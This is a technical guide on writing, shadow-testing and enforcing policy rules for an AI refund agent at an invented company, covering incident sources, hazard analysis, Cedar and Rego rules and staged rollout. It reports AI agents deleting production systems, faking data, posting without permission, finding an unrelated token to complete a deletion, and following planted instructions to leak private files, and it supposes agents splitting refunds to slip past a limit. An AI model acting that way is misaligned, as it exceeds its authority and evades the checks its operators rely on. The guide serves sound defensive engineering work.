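Public incident databases can save a team some searching. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the Replit case, including The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), under one incident number. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025) covers an experiment in which an Anthropic agent ran a shop for a month. The agent lost over 200 dollars, gave goods away without authority and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The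 last error suggests a rule that any payment account an agent sends must match one on the company's own list. The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated, so a team should check the original reports before basing a rule on it.

### Duties, and limits that already apply to staff

Some candidate rules come from outside the company. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The invented company should likewise expect to have to honour what its agent promises. Other candidates come from its contract with the payment provider and its duties under data-protection law.

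Turning a legal duty into a rule takes interpretation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) does this for the EU's AI Act. The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, so the paper's rule blocks a high-risk agent's external actions until a person approves them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a reviewer would technically meet the requirement but defeat its purpose. They expected the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them.

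Limits on staff are often the easiest candidates to find because somebody has already argued about them, but they don't automatically carry over to an agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that The Standard summarised. Hart (2026) reported in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* that two people normally have to sign off Kiro's changes, but the agent had its operator's permissions.

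Amazon disputes the emphasis and attributes the outage to a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual action. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Under either account, if two people must agree before anyone deletes a production environment, the system that carries out the deletion should enforce that requirement for every person or program that requests it.

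For the refund agent, the team can ask what a new support employee may not do in the first month. At the example company, that person can't refund more than 100 dollars alone, pay an account under fraud review, or open another customer's order out of curiosity.

### Deriving rules from a hazard analysis

Incidents reveal only what has already gone wrong somewhere. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that starts from losses an organisation can't accept and works towards the commands that could cause them. Its handbook sets out four steps, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that an engineer can trace each resulting requirement back to a hazard and a loss. Applied to an agent, the steps are:

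1. Define the losses, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out why the controller might give the unsafe command anyway.

In the invented company, the agent controls the payment system by issuing refunds, and the tool results are its feedback. The loss is money that the company can't recover, and the hazard is a customer receiving more than the company owes. For the third step, STPA has four standard cases:

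| Case | Unsafe refund command |
|---|---|
| The controller gives the command when it shouldn't | The order has already had a full refund |
| It fails to give the command when it should | The customer is owed a refund and gets none |
| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the customer has agreed to the amount |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent refunds the postage and never the goods |

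The fourth step is to explain how the first case could arise. A refund call times out, so the agent doesn't learn that the money moved and tries again. This leads to the rule that refunds on one order must never total more than the customer paid, a rule that did not come from any incident report. The second case doesn't lead to a prohibition, because refusing calls can't make an agent pay what it owes. It is still worth recording, because blocking a legitimate refund always causes this same failure.

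Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to agents. They list everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then treat the violation of each value as a loss. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar conflicts moves a work meeting because the user has booked an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and its email to a colleague reveals the reason. The losses include a leak of private information, because the user values privacy, and a late update, because the other attendees value prompt notice.

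Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from these losses and rewrite them in terms a program can check. The agent must never email a recipient information that is private to someone else, and it must email every attendee once after each change to an event. They sort such constraints into four tiers: flows to block, flows to require, flows to allow without asking, and flows that need a person's confirmation. Required flows are hard to enforce with a policy engine, because it can block a call but can't make the agent send an email. One workaround is to block every other call until the agent has sent the email.

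Doshi and colleagues support their approach with a formal model in Alloy, a language for describing systems so that a program can search them for violations. The search quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when there were no policies, but found none within the length it explored once policies were added. Harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and notifying people, remained possible, so the rules still allow useful work in the model. The researchers hadn't yet built an engine for a running agent, and their approach depends on labels such as "private" that most tools don't supply.

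*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs safety analyses. The analysis produced 21 principles for the tool's output and eight for the system around it, each with a specific enforcement point in the code. Other teams can easily assign enforcement points too. If a team can't name where a constraint would run, it can't enforce that constraint yet and should keep looking.

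*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists among the method's weaknesses its complexity and its reliance on expert judgement, which can produce inconsistent results. The four standard cases give only 12 boxes to fill in for an agent with three tools, but 120 for an agent with thirty, not counting combinations of tools. The invented company should include someone from customer support and someone from the warehouse when it fills in the boxes. The warehouse employee would object at once to a rule that blocks the second half of a two-step refund.

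### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some harmful actions look harmless one at a time. Reading an order is ordinary work, and so is sending a message, but a message to a stranger after reading an order may expose a customer's address. Kaptein and colleagues argue that ordinary access control can't express such a rule, because it decides from who is asking and which type of action they request. They define a policy as a function of four inputs:

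$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

Here *A* is the agent, *P<sub>i</sub>* is its path (the steps it has completed), *s\** is the action it proposes, and Σ is shared information about other agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy *j*. For most rules it is 0 or 1.

The paper gives eight example policies. Three of them, including the requirement that every agent has a documented owner, depend only on the agent, so the engine can check them before a task starts. The other five depend on the path the agent takes. To check these without rereading the whole path at every step, the engine can keep a few running values for each task, such as the most sensitive data read so far, whether an approval has arrived and how many steps the agent has taken.

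Kaptein and colleagues propose four templates so that compliance staff can fill in values without programming. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Template | What the staff fill in | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Which actions need prior approval | Refunds over 100 dollars |
| Sensitivity threshold | How sensitive the data may be before an external action needs intervention | Messages after an order look-up |
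| Information barrier | Which categories of data must stay apart | Fraud-investigation notes and messages to the customer under investigation |
| Execution bound | The largest number of steps in a task | 40 tool calls, where the average is five |

The paper's examples are too loose to use as written. Its approval rule checks only that an approval appears somewhere in the path, so one approval would cover every later refund in the same conversation. The refund rule has to tie each approval to one order and amount, as in Millstone and colleagues' design.

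A sensitivity rule can also be too broad. "No external message after reading restricted data" sounds reasonable, but the refund agent reads an order and then writes to a customer in nearly every task. Enforced literally, the rule would stop almost all of its work. The team has to define which recipients are acceptable. In Rego, the narrower rule might be:

```
deny contains "recipient was not on file at the start" if {
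  input.tool.name == "send_message"
  input.state.order_data_read
  not input.args.recipient in input.state.contacts_at_start
}
```

The gateway sets `order_data_read` to true after the first look-up and records the customer's contact addresses when the conversation begins. Someone who writes from an unfamiliar address can still get a reply asking for an order number. Once the agent has opened an order, it can send messages only to an address that was already on file, which also blocks the route shown in the Instagram video. If either fact is missing from a request, the rule may not match, so the gateway should refuse to send the message.

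A rule that relies on shared records can fail when calls arrive together. Two refund calls for the same order could both pass a check on the order's total if the engine reads the ledger for each before either payment appears in it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the product they describe, whose shared state can lag when many agents run at once. For refunds, the gateway can prevent this by processing one call per order at a time.

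Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, the company that makes the product. Its central argument doesn't depend on the product, because a rule about a sequence needs a record of that sequence. The probabilities are less well founded, but a first list of hard rules doesn't need them. The paper says that current scores indicate severity and that nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations.

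### Two starting positions

The team now has to decide what happens to calls that no rule covers. It can permit everything the agent does today and prohibit a few actions, or it can refuse everything it hasn't explicitly permitted.

Cedar's engine denies by default, so even the permissive position needs a permission:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"refund-agent", action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
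when { context.amount_cents > 10000 }
unless {
  context has approved_cents &&
  context.approved_cents == context.amount_cents
};
```

The first rule lets the agent make any call, including a refund of any size, so the earlier permission for refunds of up to 100 dollars is now redundant. The limit has to become a prohibition. The gateway supplies `approved_cents` only if a staff member has confirmed a refund on this order, and the `has` test keeps the prohibition in force when the value is missing.

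Under a broad permission, a forgotten prohibition lets a harmful call through, and perhaps nobody notices for weeks. Default-deny blocks legitimate calls whenever a permission is forgotten, and customers notice within minutes. Default-deny is safer for a new agent without users because the developers can add permissions as tests fail, but for an agent that handles 8,000 tasks a day, each forgotten permission disrupts customers.

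Suppose the invented company enforces default-deny with only the permission for small refunds. The engine would refuse all 38,000 daily look-ups and messages. It would still permit small refunds, but the agent could no longer open the orders it needs to issue them, so in practice the service would stop. This is easy to do by accident with AWS's product, in which the engine and each new policy enforce their decisions by default. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a policy in logging mode never affects the decision. If a cautious engineer puts the first permission in logging mode while the engine is enforcing, the engine will therefore refuse every request.

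A nearly complete list can be damaging too. For example, the team might permit look-ups by order number but forget that the agent searches by email address when a customer has lost the number. If the agent searches by email 1,200 times a day, each time in a different task, the omission disrupts 15% of tasks.

The refund agent has only three tools, so the company can permit each by name, with any arguments, and then add its prohibitions. The engine will refuse any tool connected later until the team permits it. For an agent with many tools and poor records, it is more realistic to start with a broad permission, which the team can narrow as it learns from the logs what the agent uses.

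### Ten candidates for the refund agent

The invented company has collected ten candidates. "Unknown" counts as a no until somebody finds out.

| Candidate | Source | Severe or irreversible? | Recognisable? | Rare in legitimate work? | Owner? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid | Hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finance | Keep |
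| No refund over 100 dollars unless staff confirmed that order and amount | Staff limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Support | Keep |
| No refund to an account under fraud review | Staff limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fraud team | Keep |
| No look-up of an order that belongs to another customer | Legal duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data protection officer | Keep |
| After a look-up, no message to an address that wasn't on file at the start | Incident at Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data protection officer | Keep |
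| No second refund on the same order | Hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | No | Finance | Wait |
| No more than 300 dollars in refunds to one customer in a week | Hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Finance | Wait |
| No promise that goes beyond the refund policy | Legal duty | Yes | No | Yes | Legal | Wait |
| No refund after repeated damage claims from one address | Staff practice | Yes | No | Unknown | Fraud team | Wait |
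| No refund more than 30 days after delivery | Staff limit | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Wait |

All five rules the company keeps need facts from outside the tool call. The rule on totals needs the order's price and earlier refunds. The rule on look-ups needs the name on the order and the identity of the logged-in customer, which the gateway adds to each request. Supplying these facts will probably take longer than writing the rules. The look-up rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a gift recipient asks about an order in the giver's name. The data protection officer decides that staff should handle those cases.

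Refunds over 100 dollars happen 200 times a day, and every legitimate one is supposed to be confirmed. The rule therefore moves an existing requirement out of the prompt without changing anything for customers or reviewers.

The ban on a second refund would block the agent's two-step refunds for late deliveries. The rule on totals covers most of the same risk without blocking them. The weekly cap would catch a string of small refunds to one person, but nobody knows how often an honest customer exceeds 300 dollars. The team can measure how often this happens in shadow mode before deciding.

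The rule on promises applies to free text, so it has to wait for a classifier or for spot checks by staff. The rule on repeated damage claims is unwritten, and the reviewers may not agree on how many claims are too many, so it has to wait until they write down how they decide.

The 30-day refund limit is a poor first choice, though it looked like the most obvious rule in the handbook. A late refund does little harm, and staff make exceptions every day. Support and finance also disagree about who may grant exceptions, so an engineer who encoded the limit would be deciding for them. A smaller problem is that AWS says its policy product doesn't support date and time comparisons, so the gateway would have to send the order's age as a number.

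### The case against a short list

Five rules can make people feel safer than they are. A manager who reads that the agent is "under policy control" may stop looking at its conversations, even though most of what it does still has no rule. Harm can also occur without a forbidden call. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta in which an employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An engineer followed the advice, which exposed a large amount of data to unauthorised colleagues for over two hours. A rule could have held the post until the employee approved it, but no list of dangerous operations would have included answering a forum question, and the employee might well have approved the bad advice anyway.

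A more serious difficulty is that permitted actions can be harmful in combination. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files on GitHub and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent had permission for both steps. A short list of rules about single calls would miss this, and only one rule in the first list depends on the agent's earlier steps in the conversation.

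A longer list wouldn't solve that problem. An agent with three tools can arrange five calls in 243 ways, and one with thirty tools in about 24 million, before anyone considers the arguments. Nobody can review those one by one. More rules also produce more false blocks. Kaptein and colleagues combine their policies' scores as

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

so ten rules that each assign a harmless action a 5% chance of violation together give it about 40%. The engine may then block an action that no single rule would have blocked.

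Rules are more effective when they limit the result, whatever sequence of calls produces it. The rule on order totals holds whether a timeout, a persuasive customer or planted text causes the agent to pay twice. The rule on recipients applies no matter why the agent tries to write to a stranger. Removing tools and narrowing keys also eliminates whole groups of combinations of calls at once, which is why the company took the payment key away from the agent first.

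That doesn't help with a harmful result that nobody on the team has imagined. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't deliberately plan around the rules, which they call reasonable for present agents but fragile. An agent can get past a limit without a deliberate plan. The one at PocketOS needed a token for its deletion, so it searched the machine and found one that people had created for another purpose. After a refused call, an agent may try the next available route, so the team has to consider what else it could try after each refusal.

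The invented company therefore keeps a second list of known hazards that have no rule yet, and assigns each one a person and an interim measure. The legal team reads 50 conversations a week for promises the company can't keep, and finance receives a daily report of customers with more than 300 dollars in refunds. When a manager asks whether the agent is under control, the team shows both lists.

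## Testing rules on live traffic before they block anything

The invented company has chosen five hard rules and has a gateway that could enforce them, but nobody knows how many ordinary refunds the rules would stop. The company can estimate this by running them in shadow mode, where the engine logs its decisions but the gateway doesn't apply them. Kaptein and colleagues recommend such a trial for every new policy, and Sasidharan and colleagues report that PayPal introduces new controls the same way.

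In shadow mode, a rule logs violations but doesn't block them. If the agent pays a customer twice, the rule logs a warning, but the second payment still goes through. Somebody should read the warnings every day, because the company may still recover the money if it notices the mistake quickly.

### Two switches that share a value

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has one switch for the whole policy engine and another for each rule. The engine's switch can be `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY`, and a rule's switch can be `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`. AWS documents what each combination does:

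| | Rule is ACTIVE | Rule is LOG_ONLY |
|---|---|---|
| Engine is ENFORCE | The gateway applies the rule | The engine logs the rule's result, and the gateway applies only the active rules |
| Engine is LOG_ONLY | The engine logs its decision, and the gateway blocks nothing | The engine logs the rule's result, and the gateway blocks nothing |

Both switches enforce by default, so a prohibition added to an enforcing engine without a set mode starts blocking live calls within seconds. AWS's sample code for a refund agent includes an emergency rule that forbids every refund. If the invented company created that rule with the default settings, the rule would block all 2,000 refunds a day. The documentation is inconsistent about the engine's switch. The guide gives `ENFORCE` as the default, whereas AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* marks the field as required. Setting both switches explicitly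 every time is safest.

PGXN's *ADR-003* (2026), a design decision for a small open-source project, makes logging mode the default for new installations because untested denials are risky in production.

The invented company first sets the engine to `LOG_ONLY` and every rule to `ACTIVE`. The engine computes the decision the full set of rules would produce, so a forgotten permission appears as a logged denial instead of breaking a service. Once the permissions cover normal traffic, the team switches the engine to `ENFORCE`, keeps the permissions active and moves the prohibitions to `LOG_ONLY`. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gateway* (2026) also starts from a broad permission and adds prohibitions.

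The team should turn on tracing before the trial starts. In a December 2025 test, Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* found that the ordinary logs looked the same whether the policy would have allowed or denied a call, so the tester turned to traces. Metrics give only counts, but a reviewer needs to see the individual request.

AgentCore evaluates shadowed rules before it returns the tool's result, so a slow rule could delay the agent even though it can't change the decision.

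### Matches and decision flips

AgentCore reports two main counts for a shadowed rule. `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests the rule matched, and `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts those whose outcome it would have changed. Suppose the company already enforces staff approval for large refunds and is shadowing the ban on refunds to accounts under fraud review. An unapproved $140 refund to such an account matches the shadowed ban, but the gateway already refuses it for lack of approval, so it isn't a flip.

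Switching a rule from `LOG_ONLY` to `ACTIVE` is called promotion. AWS treats flips as the main signal for it, advising that "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic". That is reasonable for a working prohibition, but a rule can also show zero flips because it is broken, because another rule hides its effect, or because it is a permission.

### A rule that can never match

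Suppose an engineer misspells the tool name `issue_refund` as `isue_refund` in a Rego rule. The rule is valid code but matches nothing, so the dashboard shows zero flips after two weeks.

AgentCore should catch this mistake. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, it compares each rule with a list of the gateway's actual tools and rejects any rule that names an unknown tool, even if the engineer has told it to ignore all findings. AWS's *CreatePolicy* describes that setting more loosely, as one that accepts a rule despite validation issues, and AWS uses it in an example of a shadowed rule. A team can check how the setting behaves by submitting a rule with a deliberately misspelt tool name.

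Such a list can't catch a wrong value in a valid rule. If a rule forbids amounts above 10,000 because its author was thinking in cents, but the tool takes dollars, the limit is $10,000 instead of the intended $100. AWS also offers an analysis that finds conditions no request could meet, but it won't flag this rule because a refund of more than $10,000 is possible in principle.

Number types may cause a subtler failure. According to a practitioner's write-up on chaosreload, AgentCore expects a decimal if a tool declares its amount as a "number", so a whole value such as 500 is incompatible unless the caller writes 500.0. If the engine skips a prohibition after such a mismatch, it would flag a refund of $140.50 but not one of $140. That consequence is a guess. The invented company avoids the problem by declaring amounts as whole cents.

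Missing facts can produce the same empty result. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary rule can use only the caller's identity and the arguments that the tool declares. To use AgentCore, the invented company would have to pass facts such as earlier refunds as extra arguments and have its own software, not the model, fill them in. If that software omits one, Cedar skips the prohibition that depends on it.

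The remedy for all of these is a test request that the rule must flag, like the 5,000-dollar refund that checks the gateway after each release. For the fraud rule, the team marks a test account as under review and requests a one-dollar refund. Because the rule is only in shadow mode, the gateway will pay the refund, so the team needs a test account where no real money moves. The team also sends a request just inside the limit, such as a refund of exactly 100 dollars, which the rule must not flag. It repeats both tests every day and excludes them from the counts.

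The emergency rule from AWS's sample code can serve as a permanent test if it stays in `LOG_ONLY`. It should match every refund, about 2,000 times a day, so a sudden drop in matches would show that evaluation or logging has stopped. The team should also watch `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, which counts requests for which AgentCore only partly evaluated the shadowed rules. If a day has 500 incomplete evaluations, a count of zero flips may have missed some.

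### Rules that change each other's results

AgentCore tests each shadowed rule with all the active rules, but not with the other shadowed rules. This matters little when testing several prohibitions, because any one of them is enough to block a call. Each call that the group would block therefore appears as a flip for at least one prohibition. If two prohibitions match the same call, it counts as a flip for both, so adding up their counts overstates how many calls the group would block.

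Shadow results are harder to interpret when a permission and a prohibition are tested together. Suppose the invented company connects a voucher tool that no active rule permits yet. The agent tries to issue 30 vouchers a day, ten of them for more than 50 dollars, and the gateway refuses them all. The team shadows a permission for vouchers and a ban on vouchers above 50 dollars. The permission shows 30 flips a day, although only 20 of those vouchers would go out if both rules were active. The ban shows none, because the gateway already refuses those calls. If an engineer concludes that the ban is useless and promotes only the permission, all 30 vouchers will go out, including the ten above 50 dollars.

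Setting the whole engine to `LOG_ONLY` tests the rules together, but it also stops enforcing the rules that are already active. Once the first rules are active, it is safer to run recorded requests through a separate copy of the complete rule set.

Rules can also interact across steps of a conversation. One rule might block the message in which the agent asks a customer to confirm an amount, and another might require that confirmation before the refund. In shadow mode, the message goes out, the customer confirms, and the refund rule shows no flips. With both rules enforced, the customer never gets the message, so the refund can't happen. Kaptein and colleagues think that finding such effects requires simulating realistic sequences of steps, and that the tools to manage them in large sets of rules don't exist yet.

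### A narrow permission beside a broad one

The invented company permits order look-ups with any arguments. It would like to permit only look-ups by order number, so an engineer shadows the narrower permission:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"look_up_order",
  resource
)
when { context has order_id };
```

This rule will show zero flips however long it runs, because a permission can only change a decision from deny to allow, and the broad permission already allows every look-up. Promoting the narrow rule would block nothing. The disruption would come later, when somebody saw zero flips and deleted the broad rule. This is an inference from AWS's description of how rules combine, so a team should confirm it with a couple of test calls before relying on it. AWS's stricter validation setting also checks for ineffective rules, so it may reject the narrow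 permission from the start.

To measure what the deletion would do, the team can write the same limit as a prohibition and shadow that instead:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"look_up_order",
  resource
)
unless { context has order_id };
```

If the agent searches by email address 1,200 times a day, this version produces 16,800 flips in two weeks. You would find the same shortfall by comparing the narrow permission's matches with the total number of look-ups.

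### How much a genuine zero proves

Suppose a rule has passed its test requests and shows no flips after 14 days and 28,000 refund calls by the agent. The true flip rate could still be above zero, because rare flips might not occur in that sample.

If the rule would flip a share *p* of all refunds, the chance of seeing none among *n* is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

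$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 28,000 calls, the bound is about 0.011%. At 2,000 refunds a day, that allows up to 0.21 flips a day, or about one every five days. Every false block would have been a flip, so the same bound applies to false blocks.

If no flips occur during the observation window, the bound is three flips per window, whatever the volume of traffic. Two weeks without a flip are therefore compatible with three false blocks every two weeks. To lower the bound to one a month, the company would need three months without a flip. For a customer-service agent, one wrongly refused refund about every five days is probably tolerable if staff can correct it. An agent whose calls stop factory machines might need the longer trial.

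The calculation assumes that refunds are independent and that traffic stays the same, and neither is quite true. If a carrier goes on strike, 300 customers may ask for late-delivery refunds in two days, and a rule that is wrong about one of them will probably be wrong about most. Two weeks of testing without a strike gives almost no information about how the rule would handle those refunds.

### Eighty-four flips

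Now suppose the company shadows the rule that refunds on an order must never total more than the customer paid. After 14 days it has 84 flips, or six a day. Reviewers judge that 80 of these refunds were legitimate:

| Flips | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | The agent refunded the goods and the postage, but the rule compared the total with the price of the goods alone | Legitimate |
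| 9 | The agent also repaid what the customer had spent on sending the item back | Legitimate |
| 4 | A call timed out and the agent refunded the same item twice | Harmful |

The rule found four real double payments, but under enforcement about 95% of its refusals would have been wrong. A lazy repair would exempt every order with a postage charge. That would remove the 71 false blocks and also let through double payments on all those orders. The better repair follows from the causes. The original condition was:

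```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  context.refunded_cents + context.amount_cents
    > context.goods_cents
};
```

The revised rule compares the total with everything the customer paid, plus any return postage that staff have confirmed:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  context.refunded_cents + context.amount_cents
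    > context.paid_cents + context.return_postage_cents
};
```

The gateway fills in both new values and sets return postage to zero if nobody has confirmed an amount. The agent must not be able to set either value. Finance owns the rule, so finance decides whether repaying return postage is acceptable.

The team runs the revised rule over the same 28,000 calls and checks that it flags the four double payments and none of the 80 legitimate refunds. The engineers wrote the revision to fit those cases, so a perfect score is unsurprising, and the rule needs another period of fresh traffic before the three-in-*n* bound applies to it.

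### Labelling the samples

The verdicts in that table depend on how the reviewers reached them. A reviewer who knows that a rule flagged a refund may look for something wrong with it. The team can mix the 84 flagged refunds with as many unflagged ones, hide which ones were flagged, and have two people judge each case separately. The reviewers should see only what was known when the agent made the call, and they should be able to mark a case as undecided if the record doesn't settle it. If they disagree, the case goes to the rule's owner.

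Past approvals provide some labels without any new labeling work. Staff reviewed about 2,800 of the 28,000 refunds, and a flip on one they approved deserves attention. The approval could still have been a mistake, since the reviewer may have checked the photograph of the broken lamp without noticing that the order had already been refunded.

Harmful refunds that a rule misses are much harder to find. If the team samples 300 unflagged refunds and finds nothing wrong, the three-in-*n* bound is 1%, which still allows 20 harmful refunds a day. For double payments, the team can do better by querying the payment ledger for every order on which the company has refunded too much. No such query exists for a rule about what the agent promised a customer.

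Large numbers of flips often have few causes, so nobody needs to judge all 16,800 email searches from the look-up rule. The team can group flips by the call's arguments, then read perhaps 50 from each large group and every one from the small groups, because those contain the unexpected cases.

### From calls to tasks

A false-block rate per call looks smaller than the harm it does, because one refusal can spoil a whole task. If each call has an independent chance *p* of a false block, the share of *k*-call tasks with at least one is

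$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| False blocks per call | Five-call tasks affected | Fifty-call tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |

At a rate of 0.1% per call, the rules would disrupt about 40 of the invented company's 8,000 daily tasks. The same rules would disrupt almost one in twenty tasks for a coding agent that makes fifty calls per task. Disrupting no more than one task in a thousand requires a rate of about 0.02% per call for the refund agent and 0.002% for the coding agent.

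The choice of denominator can make a poor rule look good. The 80 false blocks in the fortnight are 0.29% of refund calls, 0.07% of tasks and 0.014% of all tool calls. The share of refund calls is the relevant figure for a decision about the refund rule. The share of tasks is more useful for estimating how many complaints support staff will get.

Real false blocks aren't independent. They may cluster in one type of task, which affects fewer tasks but blocks the same customers every time. The team should also calculate the rate for groups such as gift recipients and customers with foreign addresses. A rule that wrongly refuses 0.1% of refunds overall might refuse every refund for a group that makes up 0.1% of customers.

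### Choosing the observation window

AWS suggests testing detectors on days or weeks of production traffic. The trial's dates matter as much as its length. A 14-day trial from the 20th to the 3rd would include month-end jobs, including any refunds that finance processes then, but one from the 3rd to the 16th would miss them all.

Even a well-timed trial can miss rare tasks. If a certain type of refund happens at random, twice a month on average, a 14-day trial has a 39% chance of seeing none. The support staff can usually name such cases, and the team can write a test request for each one. For seasonal peaks, the team has to test the rule on old logs, because few companies will keep a rule in shadow mode until the next peak.

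The count should restart after any important change, because otherwise the total mixes results from different systems. A new model or prompt can alter which calls the agent makes. Promoting another rule also alters the flips, because AgentCore compares every shadowed rule with the rules active at the time.

### Thresholds for detectors that return a score

Some rules depend on a classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1. For example, the invented company wants to block messages that promise more than its refund policy allows. Its detector scores each message for such promises, and the company has to choose the score at which the gateway refuses a message.

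AWS recommends running the detector in shadow mode at a plausible threshold, such as 0.7, and comparing its scores with a labelled set of examples. The team can then calculate precision, the share of flagged messages that are bad, and recall, the share of bad messages that the detector flags.

A test set can mislead if bad messages are more common in it than in live traffic. Suppose the company labels 50 excessive promises and 450 ordinary messages. In live traffic the agent sends 12,000 messages a day, of which about 12 promise too much:

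| Threshold | Bad messages flagged in the test | Ordinary messages flagged in the test | Bad messages blocked per day | Ordinary messages blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 of 50 | 27 of 450 | 11 | 719 |
| 0.7 | 40 of 50 | 9 of 450 | 10 | 240 |
| 0.9 | 25 of 50 | 1 of 450 | 6 | 27 |

At 0.7, precision is 82% in the test set but only about 4% in live traffic. The last row is uncertain because it is based on a single ordinary message. The true rate could plausibly be near 1%, or about 125 ordinary messages a day.

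None of these thresholds is good enough for blocking, but the detector can still flag messages for a person to read. At a threshold of 0.9, it would flag about 33 a day, six of them bad, whereas 33 messages picked at random would usually contain no bad ones.

For teams without labelled examples, AWS advises sampling scores of 0.8 to 1.0, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0 to 0.2. This leaves out 0.7 to 0.8, the messages that a threshold of 0.7 would only just block, so sampling the whole range is better. The documentation is also unclear about which scores AgentCore records, since one passage describes a score for every request and another describes scores for a "matched" rule. If AgentCore records only matches, a shadow threshold of 0.7 will leave lower scores unrecorded. Setting the shadow threshold close to zero avoids this problem.

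AWS's example then lowers the threshold to 0.65 and activates the rule in the same command. It is safer to save the new threshold in `LOG_ONLY` first, check the flips for a few days and then promote the rule unchanged.

### Replaying old traffic

A policy engine can, within minutes, replay a draft rule over the 60,000 refunds in the invented company's logs. Engineers can try ten versions of a rule in an afternoon, include last December's peak if they kept those logs, and test a set of rules together without touching the live gateway. Sasidharan and colleagues explain that PayPal can dry-run a draft budget against current usage because its gateway already stores spending by user and model.

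Replaying a rule on past actions is difficult because it requires the facts as they stood at the time. Suppose a customer received a refund on 12 May, and the fraud team put the account under review on 14 May because of it. A replay that uses today's account status flags the refund, so the rule appears to predict fraud that nobody had noticed yet. The company can reconstruct earlier refund totals from dated ledger entries, but it can't replay the fraud rule if its customer database stores only the current fraud status.

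Kaptein and colleagues list what a log needs for an auditor to reproduce a decision: the agent, its earlier steps, the proposed action, the shared facts at that moment and the version of the rules. Logs from before the engine existed will lack some of this, so the gateway should start recording it on the first day of the trial. If the team has both shadow results and a replay for the same day, it can check the log by comparing them. The same rule and facts should produce identical decisions, so any difference points to a fact missing from the log. If a detector might score the same text differently next time, the log should also keep the original score.

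Such a log holds customers' addresses and messages. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the decisions separate from the content of the steps, since many people may need the decisions for an audit but only investigators should read the content.

The team can write a rule using the first 20 days of logs and test it on the last 10 to avoid fitting it too closely to old cases. It can then run the rule in shadow mode on live traffic, because the agent and its customers may have changed since the logs were recorded.

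### What the agent would have done next

Replay and shadow mode can't show what happens after a refusal, because nothing was refused in the recorded conversation. Suppose a customer asked for a 140-dollar refund, the agent requested it, the gateway paid it, and the agent told the customer the money was on its way. A rule in shadow mode would log that it would have refused the payment, but the rest of the conversation would still follow from the payment having succeeded.

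If the refund had actually been refused, the agent might have asked a colleague for approval, told the customer that no refund was possible, or requested two refunds of 70 dollars. Two such refunds would each meet a 100-dollar limit on single refunds, so the log would show one prevented payment even though the company would still have paid the full amount. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead agents to act in ways that nobody anticipated.

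For the same reason, the first flip in a task is better evidence than later ones. If the agent pays twice by mistake and then tries a third time, a shadowed rule on totals flags both the second and third calls. If the rule had blocked the second call, the agent might never have made the third, or it might have tried five more times. The team should count affected tasks as well as calls, and treat the flips as an estimate of how often the agent will first be refused.

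## Switching on enforcement in stages

Shadow mode doesn't show what an agent does after a refusal, so the invented company will learn that only when its gateway starts refusing calls. To keep the first mistakes cheap, the team moves each rule through four stages:

1. **Log.** The rule runs in shadow mode.
2. **Warn.** The gateway returns an offending call to the agent with a reason, but lets it through if the agent sends it again.
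3. **Require approval.** The gateway holds the call until a member of staff decides.
4. **Block.** The gateway refuses the call.

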